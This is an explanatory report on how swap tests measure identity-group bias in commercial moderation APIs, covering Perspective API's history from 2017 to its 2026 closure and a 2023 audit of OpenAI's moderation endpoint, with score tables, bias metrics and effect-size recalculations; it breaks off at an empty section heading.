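# Do commercial moderation APIs flag the same insult differently depending on the group it targets?

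## How moderation APIs score text and how a swap test works

A moderation API is an online service that scores text for categories such as hate, harassment or toxicity. Websites with comment sections, social platforms and makers of chatbots send it what their users write, and use the scores to decide whether to publish the text, hold it back or show it to a human moderator. The best known are Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon sell others. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw is closing it at the end of December 2026.

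The classifiers behind these services learn from texts that people have labelled, and they can make more mistakes on texts about some groups than others. If the word "gay" appears mostly inside insults in the training data, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Mistakes can take the form of over-flagging, where the service marks acceptable text as a violation, or under-flagging, where it lets violating text through. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that OpenAI's models may have such biases. The simplest way to look for them is to take one insult, change only the group it is about, and compare the scores.

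### From a comment to a flag

When a reader posts a comment on a news site, the site's software can send it to a moderation API, which returns a list of categories, each with a score between 0 and 1. Google Cloud's service returns sixteen categories. Some are kinds of abuse (Toxic, Insult, Derogatory) and others are only topics (Finance, Politics, Legal). Google Cloud's developer guide, *Moderate text*, uses "Shut up!" as its example, and the sample response gives it 0.10 for Toxic, 0.12 for Insult and 0.04 for Derogatory. OpenAI's endpoint has thirteen categories and also gives a true-or-false verdict for each category and for the whole text.

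A score expresses confidence, not severity. In Google Cloud's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even if a reader would call the second sentence more violent. Providers that grade severity do so separately. Microsoft sorts text into four levels from safe to high, and Google Cloud's newer model version can return a severity number beside the confidence. Scores from different companies also use different scales. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion unlike that in any real collection of comments. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a Perspective score of 0.7 therefore corresponds neither to how bad a comment is nor to the share of annotators who would call it toxic. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation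 model* (2024) that it had calibrated its scores to track the probability that a text violates its policies. An auditor can therefore safely compare scores only within one service and one category.

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, the score above which a text counts as a violation. The resulting yes-or-no verdict is called a flag. Google Cloud leaves the threshold to the customer. OpenAI sets thresholds for the flags it returns but does not publish them. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted the scores of an image that the endpoint had flagged for violence at 0.35, so the threshold for that category was well below the 0.50 that many people would assume. Customers can ignore the flag and apply their own thresholds to the raw scores, but OpenAI warns in its current guide that it plans to keep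 upgrading the underlying model and that these thresholds may then need recalibrating.

Each customer decides what happens after a flag, so the same flag can lead to a request to reword on one site and deletion on another. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system for news sites that used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.80. If a comment scored above that, the software warned the writer and let them reword it. A milder second version was published immediately. If the second version still scored too high, a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment. Other sites delete texts automatically, or have a person review only those that score close to the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) also lists milder sanctions, such as age barriers, warning labels and not recommending the post. It notes that Jigsaw discourages full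 automation. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals and not as an automatic blocking decision.

### Toxicity and hate

Providers also measure different things. Perspective's main score measures toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate is, roughly, an attack on people for the group they belong to. Each provider's policy lists its own protected characteristics, the traits such as race, sex or religion that make an attack count as hate.

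"Shut up, you idiot" is toxic without being hateful. Hate speech can also be polite. For example, Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence from a research dataset that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, in a dry, academic tone. Some researchers have nonetheless used Perspective's toxicity score to study hate speech without mentioning that the two differ.

Several services score general abuse and identity-based abuse separately. Google Cloud separates Toxic from Derogatory, which covers negative comments about identity or protected attributes. Perspective has an "identity attack" score beside its toxicity score. OpenAI has no toxicity category but divides abuse into hate and harassment. It puts hateful content about unprotected groups (its example is chess players) under harassment.

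The meaning of a difference between groups depends on which score is compared. Suppose "Muslims are selfish" gets a higher hate score than "Republicans are selfish". OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but does not mention political party, so the difference may only reflect that definition. An auditor would need to check the harassment score and the overall flag before concluding that the service is more lenient about insults to Republicans. The definition would not explain a difference between Muslims and Christians, or between women and men, because it covers both groups in each pair.

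### The swap test, step by step

The swap test is based on a question that Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) asked about toxicity classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*: how would the prediction change if the text referred to a different group? The following example shows the procedure with one mild insult and three groups.

1. Write a template, a sentence with a blank for the group: "[group] are selfish". OpenAI's own engineers used a close relative, "[subject] is selfish", to build training data, as Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe.
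2. Fill the blank with identity terms, the words that name groups: "Women are selfish", "Muslims are selfish", "Republicans are selfish". Change nothing else.
3. Send each sentence to the API as a separate request, close together in time, because a provider can retrain its model without notice. Record the score for the chosen category, and the flag.
4. Subtract the scores. Three groups make three pairs, so there are three differences.
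5. Repeat with many templates and average, since any single adjective may have quirks of its own.

The number of possible pairs grows with the number of groups, so auditors usually use a fixed comparison. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues compare each marginalised group with a dominant counterpart. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, compare each group's score with the average score of all the other groups on the same template.

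A swap test can also use real comments. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. Real comments are closer to what a moderator sees, but templates let an auditor keep out any surrounding detail that fits one group better than another.

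### Two ways to measure the difference

Write s(t, a) for the score that a service gives to template t when the blank holds the identity term for group a. Over n templates, the score gap between groups a and b is the average difference:

score gap(a, b) = (1/n) Σₜ [ s(t, a) − s(t, b) ]

For the flag-rate gap, fix a threshold c and let f(t, a) equal 1 if s(t, a) is above c, and 0 otherwise. Then

flag-rate gap(a, b) = (1/n) Σₜ [ f(t, a) − f(t, b) ]

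which is the share of templates that draw a flag for group a, minus the share that draw one for group b. If the service returns its own flags, an auditor can put those in for f without knowing the threshold.

Both measures keep the sign of each difference, so opposite effects cancel. If "lazy" scores higher for group a and "greedy" scores higher for group b, the score gap can be zero even though the identity term affected the score both times. Garg and colleagues average the absolute differences instead, which detects these effects but doesn't show which group scored higher.

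The two gaps can also be very far apart in size. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Template | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| [group] are selfish | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| [group] are lazy | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| [group] are rude | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| [group] are boring | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| [group] are disgusting | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The score gap is only 0.038, but a threshold of 0.40 flags four of the five sentences about group A and one of the five about group B, a flag-rate gap of 60 percentage points. A threshold of 0.60 flags only the "disgusting" sentence for each group, so the flag-rate gap is zero. With the same classifier, the flag-rate gap depends on whether the threshold falls in the narrow range between the two groups' scores.

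A large score gap can also produce no difference in flags. If every sentence about one group scored 0.35 and every sentence about the other scored 0.05, the score gap would be 0.30, but a threshold of 0.40 would flag none of them. A flag-rate gap is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and a customer with a different threshold may see a much larger gap or none.

### Why mild insults show more than extreme ones

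In the table, the groups' scores differ by 0.01 for "disgusting" and 0.05 for "selfish". The group has the same underlying effect in both rows, but the scoring curve is flatter at "disgusting", so the gap there is smaller. The smaller gap doesn't mean the group matters less when the insult is worse.

A classifier of the usual kind adds up evidence on a scale with no upper or lower limit, whose unit is the logit, and then squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. Garg and colleagues write their classifiers in this form:

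s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of zero logits gives a score of 0.50, and one more logit of evidence raises it to 0.73. A total of about 2.94 gives a score of 0.95, and one more logit raises it only to 0.98. This flattening of the curve at high scores is called saturation. In the invented table, moving from group B to group A adds about 0.2 logits in every row.

When Prabhakaran and colleagues swapped names in comments, they found that the higher a comment's original toxicity score, the less the swap changed that score (correlation −0.48). An audit built on death threats and slurs could therefore find nearly equal scores for every group and miss a difference that "[group] are selfish" would reveal. Very bland sentences have a similar problem, because an increase of one logit raises a score of 0.05 only to 0.13.

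An auditor can try to undo the squeeze by converting scores back into logits before subtracting, but some services may not return enough decimals for this. Google Cloud's sample response gives two, and a score rounded to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a range more than one logit wide.

Saturation shrinks the gaps between scores, but sentences with similar scores can still be flagged differently. When the threshold is high on the curve, a difference of 0.01 can put one sentence above it and another below. Prabhakaran and colleagues estimated that, depending on the threshold, roughly 10 to 40 percent of the comments their model labelled toxic could change label if a name was changed, and the rate stayed high at high thresholds.

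### What the swap isolates

The rest of the sentence stays fixed, so a difference in score is the effect of the identity term. Wang and Song rely on this to separate that effect from differences in the test material. The usual alternative is to collect posts about several groups and compare the service's error rates. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this method assumes that the human labels are right and that the posts about each group come from similar distributions. If one group's posts include more borderline cases, the service will make more mistakes on them whether or not it is biased.

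A swap test assumes that replacing one term with another leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged. Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to score differently. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Insults based on stereotypes can also change meaning with the group. This is less of a problem with a plain adjective such as "selfish", though whether equal scores are the right goal even then is disputed. Because the test compares words, "gay people" and "homosexuals" may score differently despite naming much the same group, so careful auditors use several terms for each group.

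The size of the gap between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong, and two equal scores can both be wrong. If "selfish" gets 0.43 for group A and 0.38 for group B, with a threshold of 0.40, the service may be over-flagging sentences about A or under-flagging sentences about B. To decide which, someone has to judge whether calling a group selfish breaks the policy.

A swap test also doesn't measure how often such sentences appear. Hateful text with threats made up 0.017 percent of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled at OpenAI, or about one in 6,000. The texts in that traffic were also usually much longer than those in public research datasets. A 60-point gap in flag rates on three-word insults might affect thousands of commenters on one site and almost nobody on another, and only the sites and the providers have the traffic data to find out.

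## Perspective API, from the first complaints in 2017 to its closure in 2026

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 as a free service for websites with comment sections. It had developed the classifier with The New York Times and Wikipedia. Some of the training data came from 5,000 crowd workers who rated Wikipedia comments for toxicity, with ten workers rating each comment. Before the launch, the Times had enough moderators to open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles, according to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*. Jigsaw also reported that FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used the scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator.

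Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later also used Perspective to evaluate their language models' output and cut harmful text from training data. Of the 241 research papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. Perspective's errors about a group could therefore affect chatbots as well as comment sections.

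### The 2017 tests

In 2017 the magazine Wired published a map of online trolling in the United States, based on Perspective scores, in which Vermont had the most toxic commenters. A Vermont librarian, Jessamyn West, wondered what the tool counted as toxic and typed in sentences of the kind people use to introduce themselves. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) made her results widely known. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list these scores from August 2017, among others:

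| Word in the blank | "I am a … man" | "I am a … woman" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

None of these sentences insults anyone, but on a news site that ran Coral's software at its default threshold of 0.80, a reader who wrote "I am a gay black woman" would have had to reword the comment or wait for a moderator.

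The word "white" raised the score of "I am a man" from 0.20 to 0.66, above the score for a gay man, which complicates the headline comparison. Any mention of race seems to have raised scores, and "black" raised them more than "white" did, by 0.14 for men and 0.08 for women. Very small differences probably mean nothing, because the full list contains "I am a gay white woman" twice, with scores of 0.78 and 0.80.

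A Jigsaw spokesperson told Engadget that Perspective was a work in progress and that the company expected false positives. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) cites an anonymous source who said that comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words or other offensive language, and that Jigsaw was adding more context to its training data.

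Jiang and Vosoughi queried the service again in 2020. They saw clear improvements on the 2017 sentences but judged the overall results very similar to the old ones. They did not print new scores for those sentences, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The tweets they printed instead point to a different problem, which is that swearing counted for more than hostility to a group. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47.

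### Jigsaw's diagnosis and remedy

Jigsaw's researchers published their own account in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They studied research models trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, not the live service. In this data, the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, which implies that somewhat more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. Because the training data contained few harmless uses of the word, the models learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

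*Pinpointing the Bias*, a Google tutorial page for developers, adds that the human labels were correct. It says that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender really were toxic, and that the data lacked enough harmless ones. The Wikipedia figures do not support so strong a claim. By the same arithmetic, only about a fifth of the comments with "muslim" and a ninth of those with "black" were toxic. The figures also do not explain why the live service scored "I am a black man" so far above "I am a gay man", since "black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. The live model may have learned this from other data, such as the Times comments, but outsiders could not check.

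Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add harmless examples. They took 4,620 passages containing the over-represented terms from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopedia text is rarely abusive. They checked 1,000 by hand and confirmed 99.5 percent as non-toxic. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. That sensitivity may also partly explain why four-word sentences did so badly in 2017.

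To measure the effect, the researchers built the Identity Phrase Templates, a test set of about 77,000 sentences. It puts 50 identity terms into the same templates, half of them harmless ("I am a [identity] person, ask me anything") and half toxic ("I hate all [identity]"). This is a large swap test in which every template also has a known correct answer, so the researchers could count errors as well as compare scores.

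### How the pinned AUC works

Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure of bias that did not depend on a threshold. The usual choice is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Computing the AUC separately for each group misses the kind of bias that West had found. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an invented classifier that gives higher scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Among the comments with "short", the toxic ones still score higher than most of the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for the other two words. The bias shows up only when harmless comments with "short" are compared with toxic comments containing one of the other words.

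The pinned AUC forces this competition. For a term t, take a sample of the comments that contain it, add an equally large sample from the whole test set, and compute the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC(t) = AUC( sample of Dₜ + sample of D ), with both samples the same size

Here Dₜ is the set of comments with the term and D is the full set. In the invented example, "short" gets 0.79 and the other two words get 0.84. To summarise a whole model, Dixon and colleagues added up the absolute differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. They calculated similar sums for false positives (harmless sentences that the model flags) and false negatives (toxic sentences that it misses). A lower sum means the model treats the terms more equally.

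They compared the original model with the corrected one and with a control model that had received 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. They trained each model ten times.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of differences, false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
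| Sum of differences, false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Sum of differences, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

The correction barely reduced performance on ordinary comments, and extra text alone did not help in the control. But much of the bias remained. Fifty differences between rates cannot add up to more than 50, so the sums evidently pool the ten training runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 after it. For false negatives, the typical difference fell from about 7 points to 6. Even the corrected model missed the same hostile sentences more often for some groups than for others.

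Two years later Jigsaw's researchers found a flaw in the pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the measure is a weighted average over four kinds of pair. Each pair has one harmless and one toxic comment, and either comment can come from the group or from the general sample. The bias shows up mainly in pairs of a harmless comment about the group and a toxic comment from the general sample. If the test set has few harmless comments about the group, it has few such pairs, and the bias barely affects the average.

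They demonstrated this on the first version of Perspective's live toxicity model. With the original templates, "gay" had a pinned AUC of 0.87. Deleting half of the harmless sentences with "gay" cut the revealing pairs from 25 to about 17 percent of the total and raised the pinned AUC to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The original templates were perfectly balanced, so the 2017 results remain valid. But real comments are not balanced, and on them the measure could make a biased model look better or worse than it was.

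### What changed in the live service

Borkan and colleagues also compared the first live version with version 6, which Jigsaw trained with the added harmless examples. The pinned AUC on the balanced templates rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay" and from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual".

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gave a more detailed evaluation, replacing the pinned AUC with five separate measures. One of them compares harmless sentences that mention a group with toxic sentences that don't. For "homosexual", the first version of Perspective scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because it usually rated a harmless sentence with that word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. Version 6 scored 0.91. For "gay", the score rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

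Another measure compares harmless sentences with other harmless sentences, and it barely changed. A harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence from the rest of the test set about 98 percent of the time in version 1 and about 97 percent of the time in version 6, even though Jigsaw had by then lowered the scores of sentences about gay people.

The same method also covers the toxic templates, which come closer to the question of insults. These are the results for version 6, converted into probabilities:

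| Identity term | Chance that a toxic sentence with this term outscored one from the rest of the test set |
|---|---|
| gay | 85% |
| homosexual | 79% |
| lesbian | 71% |
| black | 62% |
| white | 50% |
| female | 44% |
| male | 38% |
| straight | 29% |

Without bias, every figure would be 50 percent. So in 2019 Perspective tended to give the same hostile sentence a higher score when it contained "gay" than when it contained "straight". The figures show how often one score was higher than another, not by how much, so the gaps may have been tiny. In some of the templates, a member of the group is the attacker ("I am a [identity] person and I hate your guts"), so not all of them insult the group.

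Perspective's results were less reassuring on real comments than on templates. Borkan and colleagues had people label 450,000 online comments for the groups they mentioned. On short comments, version 6 did better than version 1 for most groups, but not for black and Asian people. Jigsaw had added harmless examples term by term, and had added none for these two groups. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

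It may also leave out languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* later tested 198 neutral phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, against 0.03 for "As a French man". One sentence that ended "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions.

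Dixon and colleagues had given two examples of how the harm depends on a site's use of the scores. If a site deletes everything above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators review the highest scores first and publish what they approve, harmless comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others. Jigsaw discouraged full automation because "the models make too many errors", according to the project page of Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective. Jigsaw nonetheless presented FACEIT's warnings and bans as a success, citing a 20 percent drop in toxic messages.

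### Disabilities and famous names

Google researchers Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) ran a swap test on disability in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*. "I am a person" scored 0.08 on Perspective and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The supportive sentence "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" still scored 0.54, compared with 0.14 for "I will fight for people".

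The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences and replaced a pronoun in each with one of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that advocacy and professional guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by 0.007 on average. Discouraged phrases, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. An identity term contributes less to the score when a sentence has many other words, so the dramatic examples from 2017 and 2020, which are all very short, probably overstate what happened to typical comments.

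The cause looks similar to the one Dixon and colleagues found for "gay". In a public Jigsaw dataset, 21 percent of comments that mentioned mental illness were toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. Words about guns, homelessness and drugs were also unusually common in the comments that mentioned mental illness.

These sentences are neutral or friendly, but Prabhakaran and colleagues give a hostile example with famous names, from a toxicity model that they do not identify. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would flag the first two sentences and allow the other two. The four celebrities differ in far more than sex and race, so these scores do not establish that the model is more lenient toward insults to women or black people. They do show that even a plainly negative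 sentence can score far enough below the maximum for a change of name to affect whether it is flagged.

### HateCheck: the same hateful sentence for seven groups

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 small tests in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and dehumanising language. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No [identity] deserves to die". Most of the 3,728 cases in the final set come from templates filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. At least four of five trained annotators had to agree on whether a case was hateful.

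Röttger and colleagues ran the set through Perspective in December 2020. They used the "identity attack" score instead of toxicity, because its definition is closer to hate speech, and counted anything above 0.50 as hateful. Each group had 421 sentences that were identical apart from the identity term. Perspective classified between 79.6 percent (Muslims) and 80.8 percent (gay people and trans people) of them correctly, a difference of five sentences.

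The test could detect a disparity, as it did for two academic classifiers in the same study. One got 34.9 percent right for women, compared with roughly 70 percent for every other group, and the second got 37.1 percent right for disabled people.

The group totals mix hateful and harmless sentences, so a group with more false alarms and fewer misses could end up with the same total as the others. But Perspective caught all 546 sentences in four tests that contained only hateful sentences: direct threats, calls to get rid of a group, hate with swear words, and two-sentence insults such as "Of course they are stupid. They are just [identity] after all." Its flag rate on those tests was therefore 100% for all seven groups.

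Saturation can explain how this fits with the over-scoring of neutral sentences, because a bias that greatly raises a neutral sentence's score may not change whether a severe insult is flagged. In August 2017, adding the word "gay" to "I am a man" raised the score from 0.20 to 0.57, or about 1.7 logits. If the word added the same amount to an insult that already scored 0.95, the score would rise to 0.99, and any threshold below 0.95 would flag both versions.

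In HateCheck's tests, Perspective wrongly marked as hateful 46 percent of positive sentences such as "I love [identity]" and 96 percent of sentences such as "No [identity] deserves to die". Accuracy was nearly equal across the seven groups, so this over-scoring may have affected them all to a similar degree.

All seven groups are also frequent targets of abuse. HateCheck has no sentences about men, white people, straight people or Christians, so it could not have detected a gap like the one between "gay black woman" and "man". It also has few mild insults. It gives good evidence that Perspective did not favour Muslims over women, for example, when the sentence was harsh, but it cannot show whether "men are selfish" and "women are selfish" would have received the same score. Later audits of several services, including Perspective, compared marginalised groups with dominant ones.

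### Silent retraining and the closure

All these results describe Perspective at a particular moment, and outsiders often could not tell which version they had tested. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users pin a version or publishing a list of changes. Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, and said it could not cover every update there. Retraining was reasonable in itself, since slurs and coded language change.

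Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. A change of that size would distort any comparison between swap tests from different years. If "I am a gay black woman" scored lower in 2020 than in 2017, the cause could be Jigsaw's work on identity terms or a shift in the whole scale.

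Hartmann and colleagues also conclude that outsiders could measure Perspective's disparities but not explain them. For example, the service over-flagged African-American English, possibly because of who the annotators were, what instructions they received or which texts they saw, but Jigsaw did not document enough to show which. The annotator instructions it did publish differ from its public definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas annotators could apply the label if either condition held.

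Jigsaw published its diagnosis, its test sentences and a large labelled dataset, and then ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that such openness is rare among commercial providers, and that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw made them easy to study. But the diagnosis is based on Wikipedia comments and research models. It is convincing for "gay" but leaves much of the live service's behaviour unexplained, including its high scores for "black".

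Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own move to other problems. It will not directly help customers move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. Researchers will be able to re-examine the archived texts and scores, but without the model they will not be able to swap a word in a text and see how its score changes.

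## The January 2023 test of OpenAI's moderation endpoint

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint with the comparisons that HateCheck lacks, such as women with men and black people with white people. The endpoint gave sentences about women higher hate scores than the same sentences about men. It also scored sentences about liberals higher than those about conservatives, and sentences about Democrats higher than those about Republicans.

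David Rozado, then an associate professor at Te Pūkenga – New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, ran the test in January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He posted the results online in early February. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published his longer brief on 14 March.

### Half a million insults

Rozado put each of 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour into each of 19 sentence templates, which made 6,764 sentences per identity term. The adjectives came from his earlier research on bias in language software. He used 78 identity terms, for a total of 527,592 sentences. The terms covered gender, race, region of origin, religion, sexual orientation, disability, age, body weight, politics, education and social class.

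He sent the sentences to the endpoint, whose classifier was a model from the GPT family, and analysed only the hate scores. He then averaged the 6,764 scores for each identity term.

### The ranking and its exceptions

The ten highest average hate scores all belonged to terms for disabled, black, gay, Asian, transgender and Muslim people. Wealthy people had the lowest average, and just above them were Republicans, Republican voters, upper-middle-class people and middle-class people. The table shows where some natural pairs ranked, from 1 (highest average) to 78 (lowest).

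| Term | Place | Counterpart | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 1 | Non-disabled | 23 |
| Blacks | 2 | Whites | 25 |
| Gay people | 3 | Straight people | 27 |
| Transgender people | 7 | Cisgender people | 31 |
| Muslims | 10 | Christians | 37 |
| Fat people | 15 | Thin people | 38 |
| Women | 21 | Men | 51 |
| Elderly people | 41 | Young people | 62 |
| Uneducated people | 53 | Educated people | 68 |
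| Poor people | 56 | Rich people | 64 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

Rozado concluded that the endpoint was often, though not always, more likely to classify an insult as hateful if its target ranked as disadvantaged in "left-leaning hierarchies of perceived vulnerability". He named two exceptions. Insults about Democrats scored higher than insults about Republicans, though few people regard Democrats as disadvantaged. Insults about elderly, poor and less educated people received low scores, though these groups are vulnerable by most accounts.

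The second exception is weaker than it looks, because although elderly, poor and uneducated people all rank low, each group still ranks above its counterpart in the table. Other parts of the list contain clearer exceptions. "Whites" rank one place above "Native Americans" and well above "Chinese" and "Japanese", and Christians rank above atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses.

Much of the order also follows a simpler rule, that terms naming a trait in OpenAI's definition of hate score higher. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which describes a later model, defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Of the 37 highest terms in Rozado's ranking, 36 name one of these traits, if regional labels such as "Africans" count as ethnicity or nationality. The exception is "fat people". None of the 18 lowest terms names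 one. If the January 2023 classifier followed a similar definition, OpenAI would have wanted the low hate scores that wealthy people, university graduates and Republicans received.

The definition cannot explain the differences within pairs such as women and men, or liberals and conservatives, because it covers both groups in a pair or neither. These differences are the stronger evidence of unequal treatment, but they are harder to see in a ranking that mixes all 78 terms.

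### How large the differences were

Rozado used a one-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into variation between groups and variation within groups. Eta squared (η²) is the between-group share of the total. It was 0.078 for women and men, so the choice between these two words accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The rest comes from the adjectives and templates, the only other parts of the sentences that changed.

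It is easier to judge the size of the gap from the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For two groups of equal size, d follows from eta squared:

d = 2 √( η² / (1 − η²) ) = 2 √( 0.078 / 0.922 ) ≈ 0.58

By a common convention in psychology, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores for each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen insult to women would outscore a randomly chosen insult to men about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. On the endpoint's scale from 0 to 1, an eta squared of 0.078 implies that the average scores for the two groups differ by at most 0.28, and by less if the scores were not concentrated at 0 and 1.

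Rozado compared eight terms for political ideology and four for party, so the eta squared values for these comparisons include differences between terms on the same side, such as "leftists" and "left-wingers". The values therefore set only an upper limit on the difference between left and right.

| Comparison | Terms | F | η² | Standardised difference | Chance that the higher-scoring side wins a random comparison |
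|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 2 | 1138 | 0.078 | 0.58 | 66% |
| Left and right | 8 | 546 | 0.066 | at most 0.53 | at most 65% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 4 | 221 | 0.024 | at most 0.31 | at most 59% |

The last two columns are recalculated from Rozado's figures. The difference between women and men is medium-sized. The difference between left and right might be almost as large, but the difference between the parties is at most small.

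### Twin sentences

Rozado's analysis treats the 13,528 scores for women and men as unrelated observations, even though every sentence about women matches one about men with the same adjective and template. The sentences within each group are also related, because each adjective appears 19 times and many of the adjectives probably have similar meanings.

This makes the p-values nearly meaningless. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. For women and men, Rozado gives 1.65 × 10⁻²³⁹, which would be justified only if each sentence were independent evidence. A much stricter calculation would count each adjective once, leaving 356 observations per group instead of 6,764. With the same eta squared, F falls from 1138 to about 60, and the p-value is still below one in a billion. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for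 the gap between these two words, even though the published p-value greatly exaggerates the evidence.

Ignoring the twins also makes the effect look less consistent than it probably was. Comparing each sentence with its own twin removes the variation caused by mild and harsh adjectives. If the twins' scores had a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for sentences that differ by one word, and followed bell curves as before, the sentence about women would have outscored its twin about 82 percent of the time, not 66 percent. Rozado did not report the correlation or the share of pairs in which the sentence about women scored higher, though either would have been more informative than the F statistic.

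### Average scores presented as flags

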